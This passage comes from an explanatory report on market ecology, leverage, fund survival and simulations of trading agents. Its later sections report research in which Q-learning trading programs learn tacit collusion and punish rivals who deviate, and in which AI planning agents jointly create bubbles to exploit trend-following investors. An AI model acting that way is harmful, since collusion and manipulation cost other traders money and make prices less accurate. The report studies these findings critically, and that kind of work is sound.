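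Scholl and colleagues also arranged the strategies in a food chain by calculating how much each one's return falls when they remove another. At the mix where all the strategies earn equal returns, noise traders are at the bottom, value investors feed on them, and trend followers feed on value investors. At some other mixes the chain becomes a loop. When trend followers hold 80% of the wealth, for instance, they feed on value investors, who feed on noise traders, who profit from the price swings that trend followers cause.

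### How slowly the market becomes efficient

When Scholl and colleagues turned reinvestment back on and averaged over many runs, most starting mixes moved toward the equal-return mix. All three strategies earn 2.05% a year there, which investors could not distinguish from the 2% they would get by buying and holding the share. Scholl and colleagues call this point the efficient equilibrium, with some reservations. "Efficient" here means little more than equal returns, because daily returns stop being predictable only when trend followers hold about 40% of the wealth, and at this point they hold 23%.

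Individual runs differed greatly from the average. After 200 simulated years, the wealth shares were often more than 20% away from the equilibrium, and some substantial shifts took longer than a century. This happens because a strategy's results over a few years depend far more on chance than on any small advantage it has, so money flows to lucky strategies as well as good ones.

A standard formula gives the time needed to tell them apart. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return divided by the volatility of its returns. To detect an advantage of ΔS in the annual Sharpe ratio with a confidence of s standard deviations takes about

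τ = (s / ΔS)² years

An investment in the S&P 500 has a Sharpe ratio of roughly 0.5. A strategy with a ratio of 0.6 has an advantage, ΔS, of 0.1, so an investor would need (2 / 0.1)², or 400, years of returns to be confident at two standard deviations that it is better. Farmer had earlier calculated that it takes four years to distinguish a strategy with a ratio of 1 from random trading. Investors therefore move money into strategies with large advantages within years, but a small advantage can last for centuries.

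When Scholl and colleagues varied the reinvestment rate f between 0.1 and 3, the market approached its long-run distribution at roughly the same speed. When f was 5, one of the funds almost always went bankrupt. More erratic noise traders slowed the approach, as one would expect if luck is the obstacle.

These times assume that investors judge strategies only by their returns and that the strategies never change. A real firm can also test a rule on thousands of shares at once, as the quant funds did, and so gather evidence much faster than an investor watching a single fund. The 400 years is a fair estimate for someone choosing between two similar funds, but a high-frequency firm would notice much sooner that a strategy had stopped working.

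### Where the bad periods come from

In the simulation, volatility is low and nearly constant for most divisions of wealth among the strategies, but it rises sharply once trend followers hold too much and value investors too little. Even without news, random drift occasionally pushes the market past that point, and prices then swing violently until the wealth shares drift back.

Scholl and colleagues tested this on one 200-year run. They fitted an equation that predicts each day's volatility from the three wealth shares alone:

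volatility = 107 × trend followers − 68 × value investors + 2.4 × noise traders

The equation accounted for 79% of the variation in volatility. A similar equation accounted for 33% of the variation in mispricing, the gap between the price and the share's true value. Volatility and mispricing increase with trend followers' wealth and decrease with value investors' wealth. The worst episodes came when value investors lost a large part of their wealth quickly while trend followers were rich.

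Scholl and colleagues call both sets of predictions very good, which overstates the 33% result. They also fitted and checked the equations on the same run, so the figures are weak evidence of how well an alarm would work on a market not used for fitting. But the mechanism is plausible, and it resembles August 2007, when prices became unstable after the funds that normally dampened price swings had lost money and cut back. In the model, value investors suffer sudden losses while trend followers tend to lose gradually. The value investors' much higher leverage limit probably explains some of this, though Scholl and colleagues did not study leverage in detail.

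### The efficient-market reply

The classic argument for efficient markets is that anyone who sees a mispricing trades on it, and the trading removes it. Paul Cootner argued in 1964 that if a substantial group of buyers thought prices were too low, their buying would push prices up, and only new information would then move prices. Milton Friedman added that irrational traders lose their money to rational ones and leave the market.

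A defender of the efficient-market hypothesis could accept most of what Scholl and colleagues found. In their simulation, no strategy beats the others by a margin that investors could detect, which is close to the hypothesis's claim. The mispricing is visible only because the programmers know the share's true value, which nobody knows in a real market. Predictable volatility is also compatible with efficiency, because an investor who knows that tomorrow will be turbulent still doesn't know whether to buy or sell.

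Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz challenged the theory of efficient markets by arguing that if prices already reflected everything, nobody would earn anything by studying companies, so nobody would do the work that keeps prices accurate. Some inefficiency has to remain to pay for that work. Farmer (2021) concludes in *How market ecology, leverage and network dynamics explain market malfunction* that markets are "efficient at first order, but inefficient at second order". He quotes Fischer Black, an economist who believed in efficient markets and thought that prices are within a factor of two of fundamental value 90% of the time, which still leaves room for large mispricing.

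The two sides disagree less about whether the market is easy to beat than about whether being hard to beat makes it safe. Scholl and colleagues describe market ecology as a complement to the efficient-market theory, which they still consider useful for problems such as pricing options. Their simulation supports this position. Differences in return were small, but there were large swings in who held the money, and those swings caused the damage.

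The model is still a toy, as Scholl and colleagues say themselves. It has one share, each strategy acts as a single fund, and the rules never change. It has no order book, market makers or news other than dividends, and nothing happens within a day, so it has no bearing on the Flash Crash. The results are also sensitive to new strategies. When the appendix adds a fourth strategy, which sizes its bets to maximize long-run growth, the market becomes less stable and some strategies fail. The new strategy can itself go bankrupt if it borrows heavily during a long rise in prices and they then fall suddenly.

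### Looking for the species in trading records

To test the theory on a real market, researchers need to know who traded with whom. Scholl and colleagues compare working without this information to watching one animal eat another without knowing the species of either. They could name only two empirical studies. Kirilenko and colleagues' study of the Flash Crash sorts accounts into classes that resemble species, but its four days of data are much too short to show money moving from one class to another. The other, by Musciotto and colleagues in 2018, examines the long-term ecology of investors.

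Researchers without account records have to work from prices. *Investment Strategies Used as Spectroscopy of Financial Markets Reveal New Stylized Facts* uses investment strategies to probe market data, much as a chemist identifies a substance by the light it absorbs. Khandani and Lo used their contrarian rule in a similar way in 2007. This method can show whether a type of trade was making or losing money, but not how much money was invested in it.

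A chapter of *The interface between physics, biology, economics and information theory* tries to estimate the interactions between market entities. It models natural selection in markets with the replicator equation, in which a type grows when it does better than average, and obtains the payoffs between each pair of entities using pairwise maximum entropy. This statistical method picks the probability distribution that reproduces the observed averages and correlations while assuming as little else as possible. It shares a weakness with price-based crowding measures, because the correlations may only reflect a common reaction to news.

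Supervisors are better placed, because they can see firms' balance sheets and the names behind orders. In *An ecological perspective on the future of computer trading*, a study for the British government, Farmer and Skouras discussed the data needed and possible early-warning signs of crashes. In his 2021 slides for the Bank of Canada, Farmer still presented a test of the hypothesis as something regulators could do, and compared the goal to weather forecasting. He also described a simulation of Europe's largest financial institutions that avoids the secrecy problem. Its builders knew the limits on the firms' borrowing but not their strategies, and in a crisis those limits determine much of what a firm does. This is probably the most practical part of the programme, though it does not try to identify species.

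### Evolving trading agents

In Scholl's model, every trader follows a one-line formula. *FinEvo* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates 20 types of trader, including traditional rules such as trend following, neural networks that forecast prices, programs that learn by trial and error, and agents that use OpenAI's language model GPT-4o mini to read the news. All of them trade in one order book, so each type's results depend on the others, whereas most tests of a new strategy replay past prices, which cannot react to it.

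Three forces change the proportion of traders x(k) using strategy k. Leaving out the random part, the change in one step is

Δx(k) = β × x(k) × [V(k) − V̄] + μ × [m(k) − x(k)]

V(k) is the strategy's estimated long-run value and V̄ is the average across all traders. The β term is selection, which moves traders toward strategies that look better than average. The μ term, which Zou and colleagues call innovation, pulls the population toward a randomly drawn mix m, representing imitation and experiment. Suppose a strategy has 10% of the traders, its V exceeds the average by 0.5, β is 0.2, μ is 0.05 and its share in m is 5%. Selection adds one percentage point and innovation removes a quarter of a point, bringing the strategy to 10.75% before the third force, a random disturbance, is added.

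Zou and colleagues ran each setting 128 times. In one experiment, they released strongly good or bad news to the market between noon and 1:30 p.m. Good news spread the traders over more strategies, while bad news concentrated them in a few that used language models. In another experiment, based on real news for 7 July 2025, most strategies lost money and two forecasting networks, TimeMixer and Informer, won.

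Zou and colleagues agree with Scholl and colleagues that a strategy's success depends on its competitors, and they reached this result with far more varied traders. They also report that innovation contributes steadily to volatility throughout a shock, but this follows from their formula, in which innovation's contribution depends only on fixed settings. They interpret a positive correlation between two strategies as cooperation. By Farmer's reasoning, it may instead be a sign of competition, since two funds that make the same trades at the same time have similar results and cost each other money.

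The scale of the returns is another reason for caution, since no large stock market produces such extreme gains and losses in a day. Zou and colleagues describe the drawdowns, the falls from a strategy's previous peak, as large. If their figures are fractions, TimeMixer fell 79% from a previous peak during the day and still finished with nearly eight times the money it started with.

### Disciplined and rule-of-thumb traders

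Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, returns to Friedman's claim that irrational traders disappear. The model has two types: disciplined traders, who process information well, and rule-of-thumb traders, who rely on emotion, simple rules or trends. If x is the proportion of disciplined traders, the two types do as well as

disciplined: a + b × (1 − x) − κ(R)

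rule-of-thumb: c + d × x − κ(N)

The constants a and c are baselines, and the κ terms are costs. A positive b means that disciplined traders profit from the others' mistakes. A positive d means that rule-of-thumb traders benefit from the accurate prices and the liquidity that disciplined traders supply. The type that does better grows.

In Zhang's numerical example, a, b and c are 1, d is 0.6, and disciplined trading costs 0.4 while following rules of thumb is free. Disciplined and rule-of-thumb traders do equally well when 37.5% of traders are disciplined. Disciplined traders gain ground below that proportion because mistakes are plentiful, and lose ground above it because they have competed away much of their own profit. Any market that starts with both types therefore moves to 37.5%.

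Cheaper computing lowers the cost of discipline. If that cost falls from 0.4 to zero, the disciplined proportion rises to 62.5%, but rule-of-thumb traders disappear only if discipline costs at least 0.6 less than trading by rule of thumb. This is a clear answer to Friedman if b and d are positive, but Zhang has no data on either.

When b and d are negative, the same balance point becomes a tipping point. With b at −1, d at −0.6 and a cost of 0.4 for the rule-of-thumb traders instead, a market that starts with 40% disciplined traders ends up entirely disciplined, while one that starts with 35% ends up with none. Zhang suggests that crowding among similar models, as in August 2007, could make a stable mixture unstable in this way.

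The paper does not derive that suggestion, and the suggestion fits its equations badly. Crowding means that disciplined traders do worse as they become more common, but this already happens in the stable case and holds the mixture together. The mixture would become unstable only if disciplined traders did better relative to everyone else as their numbers grew. Crowding could have that effect only if it hurt rule-of-thumb traders more than disciplined ones, but in August 2007 the heaviest reported losses were at the quant funds themselves.

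## Whether competition among funds rewards thin safety margins

A fund that keeps part of its capital in reserve earns less in a good year than a rival that invests everything and borrows more, but it loses less in a bad year. If foolish traders go broke and leave the market, as Friedman argued, competition should weed out reckless borrowers. But investors choose between funds long before the worst year arrives, and until then a fund that borrows too much can look better than its rivals.

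### How fast a leveraged fund grows

Suppose a position earns an average of m a year above the cost of borrowing, with a volatility of s. A fund that holds its leverage at L, by buying more after gains and selling after losses, grows in the long run at roughly

g = Lm − L²s²/2

on top of the interest rate. The first term is the average profit, which rises in proportion to leverage. The second is the cost of volatility, which rises with the square of leverage. This cost exists because a loss does more damage than an equal gain repairs. A fund that gains 50% one year and loses 50% the next has only 75% of its money left.

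The formula follows from taking logarithms, which turn compounding into addition. If the position returns r in one short period, the fund's capital grows by a factor of 1 + Lr, and the logarithm of that factor is about Lr − L²r²/2. Over many periods, r averages m and r² averages s².

The slope of g is m − Ls², so growth is fastest when L = m/s². If m is 3% and s is 10%, the best leverage is 3.

| Leverage | Long-run growth above the interest rate |
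|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 1.5 | 3.4% |
| 3 | 4.5% |
| 4.5 | 3.4% |
| 6 | 0% |
| 8 | −8% |

Overestimating m hurts growth more than underestimating it by the same factor. A manager who thinks m is 6% chooses leverage of 6, and the fund never grows. One who thinks it is 1.5% chooses leverage of 1.5 and still gets three-quarters of the best possible growth. If Farmer was right that even the best traders easily make errors of this size, most managers should borrow less than their own estimates suggest.

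The best leverage also changes as a fund grows. *Optimal growth trajectories with finite carrying capacity* (2015) extends the calculation to a fund whose average return falls as its position grows, as in Farmer's model. If the average return m halves, volatility has to fall by about 30% to justify the same leverage. Before August 2007, quant managers borrowed more as their returns shrank, which made sense only if markets stayed calm.

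### Ahead in most years, behind after thirty

The formula assumes normally distributed returns. Under that assumption, a fund with leverage of 4.5 would beat one with leverage of 3 in about 47% of single years and would be ahead after 30 years about a third of the time. A fund's track record is even more misleading when its strategy makes small gains in most years and occasionally takes a large loss, because the fund that borrows too much then earns more in most years.

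Suppose a position gains 5% above borrowing costs in nine years out of ten and loses 20% in the tenth. Leverage of 2.5 would maximize its long-run growth. Two funds each start with $100 million, one with leverage of 2 and the other with leverage of 4.

| | Leverage of 2 | Leverage of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Return in a good year | +10% | +20% |
| Return in a bad year | −40% | −80% |
| Capital after nine good years | $236 million | $516 million |
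| Capital after the bad year that follows | $141 million | $103 million |
| Capital after three such decades | $283 million | $110 million |

The fund with more leverage outperforms its rival in 27 of 30 years but ends up with well under half as much money. If bad years occur at random, an investor who compares five-year records will find the riskier fund ahead 59% of the time. About 4% of such funds would have no bad years in 30 and turn $100 million into nearly $24 billion, so anyone who studied only the most successful funds would conclude that heavy borrowing works.

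The simple formula, m/s², also does badly here. The position has an average return of 2.5% and a volatility of 7.5%, so the formula gives a leverage of about 4.4, at which a fund would lose roughly a third of its capital every decade. The formula is a reasonable guide only when very large losses are as rare as the normal distribution implies, and in most markets they are more common.

### Kelly's rule and the survival of the well informed

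*Kelly Criterion* (Lototsky and Pollok, 2020) traces the growth-maximizing rule to John Kelly, who worked it out at Bell Labs in 1956 for a gambler betting repeatedly on a biased coin. If the coin wins with probability p and pays even money, the gambler should stake a fraction 2p − 1 of the current bankroll each time. With a 55% chance of winning, the stake is 10%. The mathematician and hedge fund manager Ed Thorp later used the rule for decades in gambling and investing.

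Given enough bets, a Kelly bettor almost certainly ends up richer than someone who keeps staking a different fraction. But *Growth Optimal Investment and Pricing of Derivatives* notes that maximizing growth is the best policy only for investors with logarithmic utility, who value each doubling of wealth equally. Others may reasonably prefer steadier returns or a small chance of enormous wealth. The paper also notes that making enough bets may take longer than most investors have.

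Kelly's gambler has no influence on the odds, but economists have also asked who survives when investors set prices by trading with one another. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) studies economies with complete markets, where for any possible future event people can buy a contract that pays out if it happens. It shows that survival in these economies depends only on how patient people are and how accurate their beliefs are, not on their appetite for risk. One reason is that people also decide how much to spend, so a timid investor can make up for low returns by saving more.

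That result favors careful investors, but it depends heavily on complete markets. Blume and Easley find that in incomplete markets it can fail, and investors' preferences can affect who survives. Hedge funds operate in incomplete markets, since no fund can buy a policy that pays out whenever its lender demands money on the same day that its rivals are selling. A fund can therefore be right about what a share is worth and still fail because it could not keep its position long enough. Hedge funds also manage other people's savings, and clients who leave after two poor years can shrink a cautious fund however patient its manager is.

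### Borrowing, growth and collapse in a simulated market

Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos (2009), in *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility*, simulate funds that compete for clients and differ in how readily they borrow. The funds trade a single asset, which they all correctly value at $1, and buy it only when the price is lower. Noise traders cause the price swings. Clients move money into funds whose recent returns beat a benchmark and out of the others.

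Each fund decides how much of the asset to hold by the rule

value of holding = β × (1 − price) × capital

up to a leverage limit that the lender sets. A high β means an aggressive fund. Suppose the price is 90 cents, the limit is 5, and two funds have $100 of capital each. A fund with a β of 10 holds $100 of the asset and has no debt. A fund with a β of 50 holds $500 and owes $400.

If the price then falls to 88 cents, the cautious fund has $97.78 and its target holding is 1.2 times that amount, so it buys about $20 more. The aggressive fund's capital has dropped to $88.89, and its holding is now 5.5 times its capital. It must sell about $44 of the asset, even though by its own rule the asset is a better bargain than before.

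In general, a fund at its limit has to sell

L × (L − 1) × percentage fall in price × capital

A 1% fall forces a fund with leverage of 2 to sell an amount equal to 2% of its capital. At a leverage of 5 the figure is 20%, and at 10 it is 90%.

While the funds are below their leverage limits, they buy whenever the price drops, which reduces volatility. Aggressive funds earn the most in these calm periods and attract the most new money, which raises the average leverage of the whole market. Eventually a burst of selling by noise traders pushes several funds over their limits at once. Their forced sales lower the price and push other funds over their limits too. Thurner and colleagues found that the selling that set off these crashes was not unusually large.

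The crashes mostly destroyed the aggressive funds. In one run with ten funds and a leverage limit of 20, two crashes each wiped out all but the two most cautious funds, and one of the survivors then dominated the market for long periods. Caution won in this market only after a crash, and leverage built up again when new aggressive funds later replaced the failed ones.

Thurner and colleagues also directly tested the pressure to borrow. They gave nine funds a leverage limit of 3 and varied the tenth fund's limit from 1 to 10. On average, over 50 simulations of 100,000 steps each, the tenth fund's clients earned more as its limit rose above the others'. These averages include crashes, but they are weaker evidence than they seem that the market rewards thin margins in the long run, because failure has limited consequences in the model. When a fund defaults, the bank absorbs the losses and keeps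 lending to the others, and after a short wait a new fund with the same settings and fresh capital replaces the failed one. A fund that had to bear its own losses, like the one with leverage of 4 in the earlier example, might do much worse.

The model also produces "fat tails", which means extreme price moves are much more common than under a normal distribution. For large R, the chance of a fall bigger than R shrinks roughly as R^−γ. When γ is 3, a typical value for American shares, a fall twice as large is eight times rarer. Under a normal distribution, a fall of six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than one of three. In the model, γ drops as the leverage limit rises, passes 3 at a limit of about 7.5, and levels off near 2.5.

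A newer simulation supports only part of this. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026) varies leverage and the strength of the price anchor, the pull that keeps prices near fundamental value. With the weakest anchor, the exponent fell from 6.5 without leverage to 2.3 at the highest leverage setting, so borrowing again made extreme moves more common. Thurner and colleagues also attributed the clustering of volatile days to leverage, but in this simulation borrowing barely changed the clustering, while weakening the anchor roughly doubled it.

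### When every lender tightens at once

Banks often lower their leverage limits when markets become volatile. For a bank with one client, this is prudent. Thurner and colleagues tried it on all the funds together, with the limit

adjusted limit = limit / (1 + 100 × recent variance of returns)

and a minimum of 1. Suppose the normal limit is 10. When volatility is 3.5% per step, the adjusted limit is 8.9, and when it reaches 10% the limit is 5. A fund with $100 of capital and $890 of the asset would then have to sell about $390 of it, even if the price had not moved since the day before.

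More funds defaulted under the adjusted limit than under the fixed one when the normal limit was between 7 and 15, even though the adjusted limit is never higher. Prices were also more volatile and further from the asset's true value. The extra selling came when prices were already falling, and the limits rose again in calm periods, which allowed the next build-up.

The result depends on funds being forced to sell when they reach their leverage limit. Thurner and colleagues say that their rule for the funds' demand is fairly arbitrary, and that there would be no spiral if failing funds handed their shares to the bank and the bank kept them. The model also assumes maximal crowding, since every fund trades the same asset and agrees on its value. It is best read as showing how lenders can make a crowded market worse, and a regulator could not use it to choose between limits of 5 and 10.

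### What hedge funds' reserves reveal

Large hedge funds report their reserves to the SEC in confidence, so outsiders cannot see how much each one keeps. In *Hedge Fund Liquidity Management* (2024), Aragon, Ergun and Girardi, who all worked at the SEC, used the filings of 1,953 funds from 2013 to 2022. They define a fund's liquidity buffer as its free cash plus what it could still borrow. The average buffer was 41.5% of net assets.

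Some funds need larger buffers than others, because their assets are hard to sell or because clients and lenders can withdraw money at short notice. Aragon and colleagues therefore predicted each fund's buffer from its circumstances and compared it with the actual buffer. Every quarter, they sorted funds into ten groups by the difference and tracked their returns over the next three months.

The funds with the thinnest buffers beat their benchmark by 0.42% a month before fees, compared with 0.19% for those with the thickest, a gap of almost three percentage points a year. Funds with thin buffers also tended to keep them. Those that started in the lowest group had an average rank of 2.4 out of 10 three years later.

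In March 2020 the thin-buffer funds did 4 percentage points worse. Their usual advantage of 0.23% a month would make that up in about 17 months, so they would still be well ahead if a crisis of that size came once a decade. The comparison is rough, because the monthly figures are adjusted for market risks and the 4 points are not. With the adjustment, the March gap disappears, which suggests that these funds lost more because they were more exposed to credit risk.

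This evidence doesn't prove that thin reserves cause high returns. Aragon and colleagues think the cause is skill, because managers with good ideas invest more of their money. In support, they show that the shares these managers held did unusually well around earnings announcements. A less skilled manager who copied their thin reserves would take on the same risk without having the good ideas. The period also includes only one severe crisis, which ended quickly after central banks stepped in.

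The harm to everyone else is easier to see. In the first quarter of 2020, thin-buffer funds sold more of their shares than other funds did, and this gap was larger than the gap between highly leveraged funds and the rest. Shares that thin-buffer funds owned heavily fell further in February and March, then recovered in the following months, a sign of hurried selling like the rebound of August 2007. Regulators could require bigger reserves, but Aragon and colleagues warn that this would mostly restrain the best-informed managers and make prices less accurate in normal times. Alquist and Lewis (2025), in *Hedge Funds and Financial Stability*, also stress that hedge funds improve liquidity and price discovery, though Alquist works for the industry's trade association.

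### Two risks that no single fund can remove

A careful manager can choose modest leverage and hold a large reserve, but cannot see how many rivals are in the same trade. Stein (2009), in *Presidential Address*, argues that this matters most for "unanchored" strategies, which have no estimate of fair value. A value investor who thinks a share is worth $50 stops buying at $50, however many others have bought. A momentum fund buys because a price has been rising, so it cannot tell from the price when the trade is full.

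Suppose that shares that have just risen sharply usually gain another 4%, and that each fund that buys them pushes the price up by 0.2%. Twenty funds would use up the whole gain. If 40 buy, the price overshoots by 4%, and the last 20 lose money when it falls back. While they are buying, each fund sees the price keep rising, as it expected.

Stein's other concern is that a fund chooses its leverage by weighing its own profits against its own losses, ignoring the losses its forced sales would cause others. Suppose extra borrowing earns a fund $1 million a year and adds $600,000 a year to its expected crash losses. The fund expects to gain $400,000 a year, so it borrows. If its sales in a crash would also cost each of nine rivals an average of $100,000 a year, the ten funds together are $500,000 a year worse off. When all ten borrow this way, each ends up worse off than if none had. Stein thinks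 capital regulation can help in some cases.

Ordinary diversification can have a similar hidden drawback. In a hypothetical market with two funds and two assets, A and B, the assets move independently. Each year, each asset has a 15% chance of losing 30% of its value and a 5% chance of losing 60%, and otherwise holds steady. A fund fails if it loses 40% or more.

| | Chance that a given fund fails | Chance that both fail |
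|---|---|---|
| One fund holds only A, the other only B | 5% | 0.25% |
| Both hold half A and half B | 1.75% | 1.75% |

Splitting the money makes each fund almost three times safer. It also makes them identical, so when one fails the other does too, and a joint failure becomes seven times as likely. This matters because other firms can usually take over the positions of one failed fund, but may not be able to absorb many at once. A supervisor who looks at the funds one at a time would approve of the change, and so would each fund's clients. Only a rule that makes the funds differ would lower the chance of a joint failure again, but it would also make each fund a little less safe.

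### Many teams under strict loss limits

Hedge fund clients do pay for some kinds of caution. Hedgeweek's *BoE’s Bailey warns of potential multi-strat stability risks* reports that multi-manager funds have attracted most of the money flowing into hedge funds. These firms divide their capital among many independent trading teams and cut off a team that loses too much. The newsletter youngandcalculated, a non-authoritative source written for quantitative traders, names Millennium, Citadel, Point72 and Balyasny as examples and gives 5% as a typical loss limit.

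The limits protect clients from a single disastrous bet, but a firm made up of many small, hedged bets can borrow a great deal. Suppose 100 teams of equal size each have a volatility of 5%, and their results are uncorrelated. The firm's volatility is then 0.5% before borrowing and 5% with leverage of 10. If the correlation between the teams rises to 0.2 because they turn out to hold similar trades, the firm's volatility at the same leverage jumps to about 23%. By the growth formula, with the same average return, the best leverage falls to about 1/21 of what it was. The growth of these firms is therefore weak evidence that the market rewards large safety margins. Clients may just like steady returns, which diversification and borrowing can produce together for years.

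Strict loss limits can also make several firms sell at the same time. Suppose three firms each close a team's positions once it has lost 5%, and their teams own the same shares and have lost 5%, 4.5% and 4%. The first firm sells, which adds half a percentage point to each of the other teams' losses. The second team has now lost 5%, and when its firm sells, the third team reaches 5% as well. If the second and third firms had limits of 7.5% and 10%, the selling would have stopped after the first.

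Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has warned that correlated activity and aggressive risk management at multi-strategy firms could worsen instability in times of stress. Tom Leake of Capstone, which is one of these firms, says in *How ‘re-correlation’ risk could cause a pod-shop unwind* that "a big, correlated unwind would be very painful". According to Hedgeweek, defenders of the model reply that central risk controls make disorderly selling less likely, although they accept that crowding and total leverage are hard to monitor as they build up. They have a point about risk controls, because a firm that cuts a losing team early sells less than one that waits for a margin call.

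These are opinions, and nobody has published a measurement of several multi-manager firms hitting their limits and selling together. The nearest evidence concerns funds more generally. *Understanding hedge fund leverage targeting and fire sales*, a policy brief from SUERF, a European association of central bankers and economists, cites research in which internal limits on value-at-risk (an estimate of the loss a portfolio should only rarely exceed) added to fire sales. The thin-buffer funds' selling in March 2020 fits this pattern, although Aragon and colleagues did not study loss limits. However, there is no sign that the funds' cuts in leverage in the summer of 2026 set off a spiral.

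## Experiments with learning agents in simulated markets

Outsiders cannot check whether multi-manager firms would all sell at once, but researchers can rerun the same day repeatedly in a simulated market. Most of the simulations described so far used traders that followed fixed formulas. Other economists have used learning agents, programs that learn to trade through training, to see whether they compete, panic, copy one another or inflate bubbles.

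### Q-learning programs and language models

In Q-learning, a program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can face and a column for each action it can take. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit from taking that action in that situation. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to see what happens. After each trade it updates one cell:

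new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how much the latest result counts, and ρ sets how much future profits count. If the old estimate is $20, the trade earns $50, α is 0.1 and ρ is zero, the new estimate is $23. The program starts with no information about the market and makes fewer random choices as training goes on.

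A language model prompted to trade reads a description of the market and replies with a decision. It has already learned from a huge body of text, including finance textbooks and accounts of past bubbles. In the experiments below, gains and losses do not retrain it, though a prompt may remind it of earlier rounds. Its decisions therefore rely mostly on what people have written, unlike those of a Q-learning program, which learns only from its own experience.

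### Collusion without an agreement

Tacit collusion means that rivals keep their profits above the competitive level without communicating. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that Q-learning programs setting prices for competing goods learn to overcharge and to punish rivals that deviate from the high prices. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether speculators would behave similarly.

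In their market, a new asset trades in each period and then pays out its true value. Two programs know that value in advance. They trade alongside a noise trader, whose orders are random, and a group of investors who ignore news and buy less as the price rises. A market maker sees the total orders and sets the price from the record of the last 10,000 periods.

The two programs have a reason to limit their orders, because their own trades move the price against them. Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than everyone else expects, and every 1,000 shares bought raise the price by $1.

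| Orders | Price rise | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both buy 4,000 | $8.00 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Both buy 3,000 | $6.00 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| A buys 4,500, B buys 3,000 | $7.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

The pair earns most when each buys 3,000, but either could then earn more by buying 4,500. At 4,000 each, neither gains by changing its order, so that is the competitive outcome. The smaller orders also make the price less accurate. When the asset is worth $12 more, the price rises by $6 if each buys 3,000 and by $8 if each buys 4,000.

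Each program chose among 15 order sizes based only on the current value, the last value and the last price, so its table had 46,500 cells. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 independent sessions of each experiment. A session ended once neither program's strategy had changed for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At every level of random trading, the programs' average profit lay between the competitive and perfect-cartel levels. It was highest when random trading was either very light or very heavy, for different reasons.

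When random trading is light, a program can infer from the price how much its rival traded. In the example, a rise of $7.50 instead of $6 means somebody has bought too much. The programs learn to trade lightly after modest price moves and heavily after large ones, so a program that trades too much today faces a more aggressive rival tomorrow.

The programs learn this threat without being programmed to make it. Early in training, both choose mostly at random, and heavy trading looks most profitable against a random rival. Once both trade heavily, the profit from doing so shrinks. Through occasional random choices, they then learn that light trading is more profitable after a modest price move if the rival is also trading lightly. After a large move, heavy trading remains the best response, and this acts as the punishment. Dou and colleagues call the result collusion through "artificial intelligence".

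When random trading is heavy, a program can infer little about its rival from the price, so retaliation cannot work. The programs still earn more than they would if they had learned correctly, because both wrongly learn to avoid large orders. Suppose a program places a large buy order and the noise trader happens to buy as well. The program pays a high price, loses money, and lowers its estimate of the profit from large orders so far that it stops placing them and therefore never learns that the loss was bad luck. If the noise trader happens to sell instead, the program makes a big profit and overrates large orders, but it keeps placing them and the estimate comes back down. Only the pessimistic errors last, and they are most common for large orders, whose profits depend most on luck. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

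Making the programs more patient also helps to tell the two mechanisms apart, because it strengthens retaliation but has little effect on the shared mistake. Adding speculators weakens both. Under either mechanism, more collusion makes the market less liquid and its prices less accurate.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means having a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues say in their abstract that there is no agreement, communication or intent. The traders on the other side lose the same amount whether or not the behaviour is called collusion. Still, Brown has a point about the shared mistake, which Dou and colleagues concede may not count as collusion in Calvano's sense. Retaliation is harder to dismiss, because each program's behaviour does punish the other for competing.

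The bigger doubt is whether this would happen outside a simulation. Dou and colleagues note that hedge funds often train programs in simulated markets before letting them trade. But a fund that trains alone does not face its rivals' actual programs there, and a program can learn retaliation only by trading against others that retaliate. The very long training time may matter less with newer methods. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* cites work in which a modern learning method reached above-competitive prices much sooner than Q-learning did. The number of rivals also matters, and most markets have far more than two informed traders, though a handful of firms won most of the London speed races.

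### Speculators that plan ahead

The speculators in that experiment gain by trading too little. In a follow-up, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, the same three economists studied agents that plan by anticipating how today's trades will change tomorrow's market, and these agents gain by trading too much. The market has a few informed speculators, trend-following investors, and arbitrageurs with limited means. The speculators buy aggressively together, which creates a bubble, and then sell together. Goldstein (2026) reports that learning programs find this pattern by themselves and that prices become more volatile. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (13 October 2026) describes this pattern as a way of manipulating trend-following investors.

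Suppose a share is worth $100, and its price rises by $1 for every 1,000 shares bought, net of sales. Two speculators buy 2,000 shares each, at $104. Trend followers see the rise and buy 6,000 shares the next day while the speculators sell their 4,000, so everyone trades at $106. The speculators make $4,000 each. When the trend followers give up and sell, the price drops back to $100 and they lose $36,000. A speculator who tried this alone would cause half the rise, attract half the buying and make only $2,000, so each speculator does better when the other takes part.

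An arbitrageur who knew the share was worth $100 would sell at $104 and end the bubble, so it matters that arbitrageurs have limited means. The scheme also needs a supply of trend followers, and real ones would run out of money or patience after enough losses. Goldstein also cautions that early theoretical work suggests human traders may still have the advantage over AI in many cases.

### Runs on a sound fund

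Learning can also make programs worse off. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, tested how AI investors behave when they can pull their money out of a fund. Fifty investors own one share each. Twenty never leave, and the other 30 choose between taking $1 now and staying until the fund's investments mature. To pay out $1, the fund has to sell $1.25 of assets, and the investors who stay bear the loss. If W investors leave, staying pays

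2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) dollars

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. At a θ of 0.6, staying pays $1.20 if nobody leaves, $1.00 if 20 leave, and $0.79 if all 29 others leave. Below 0.5 it is always better to leave, and above about 0.76 it is always better to stay (the paper gives 0.77). In between, the best choice depends on the others, so everyone staying and everyone leaving are both stable outcomes.

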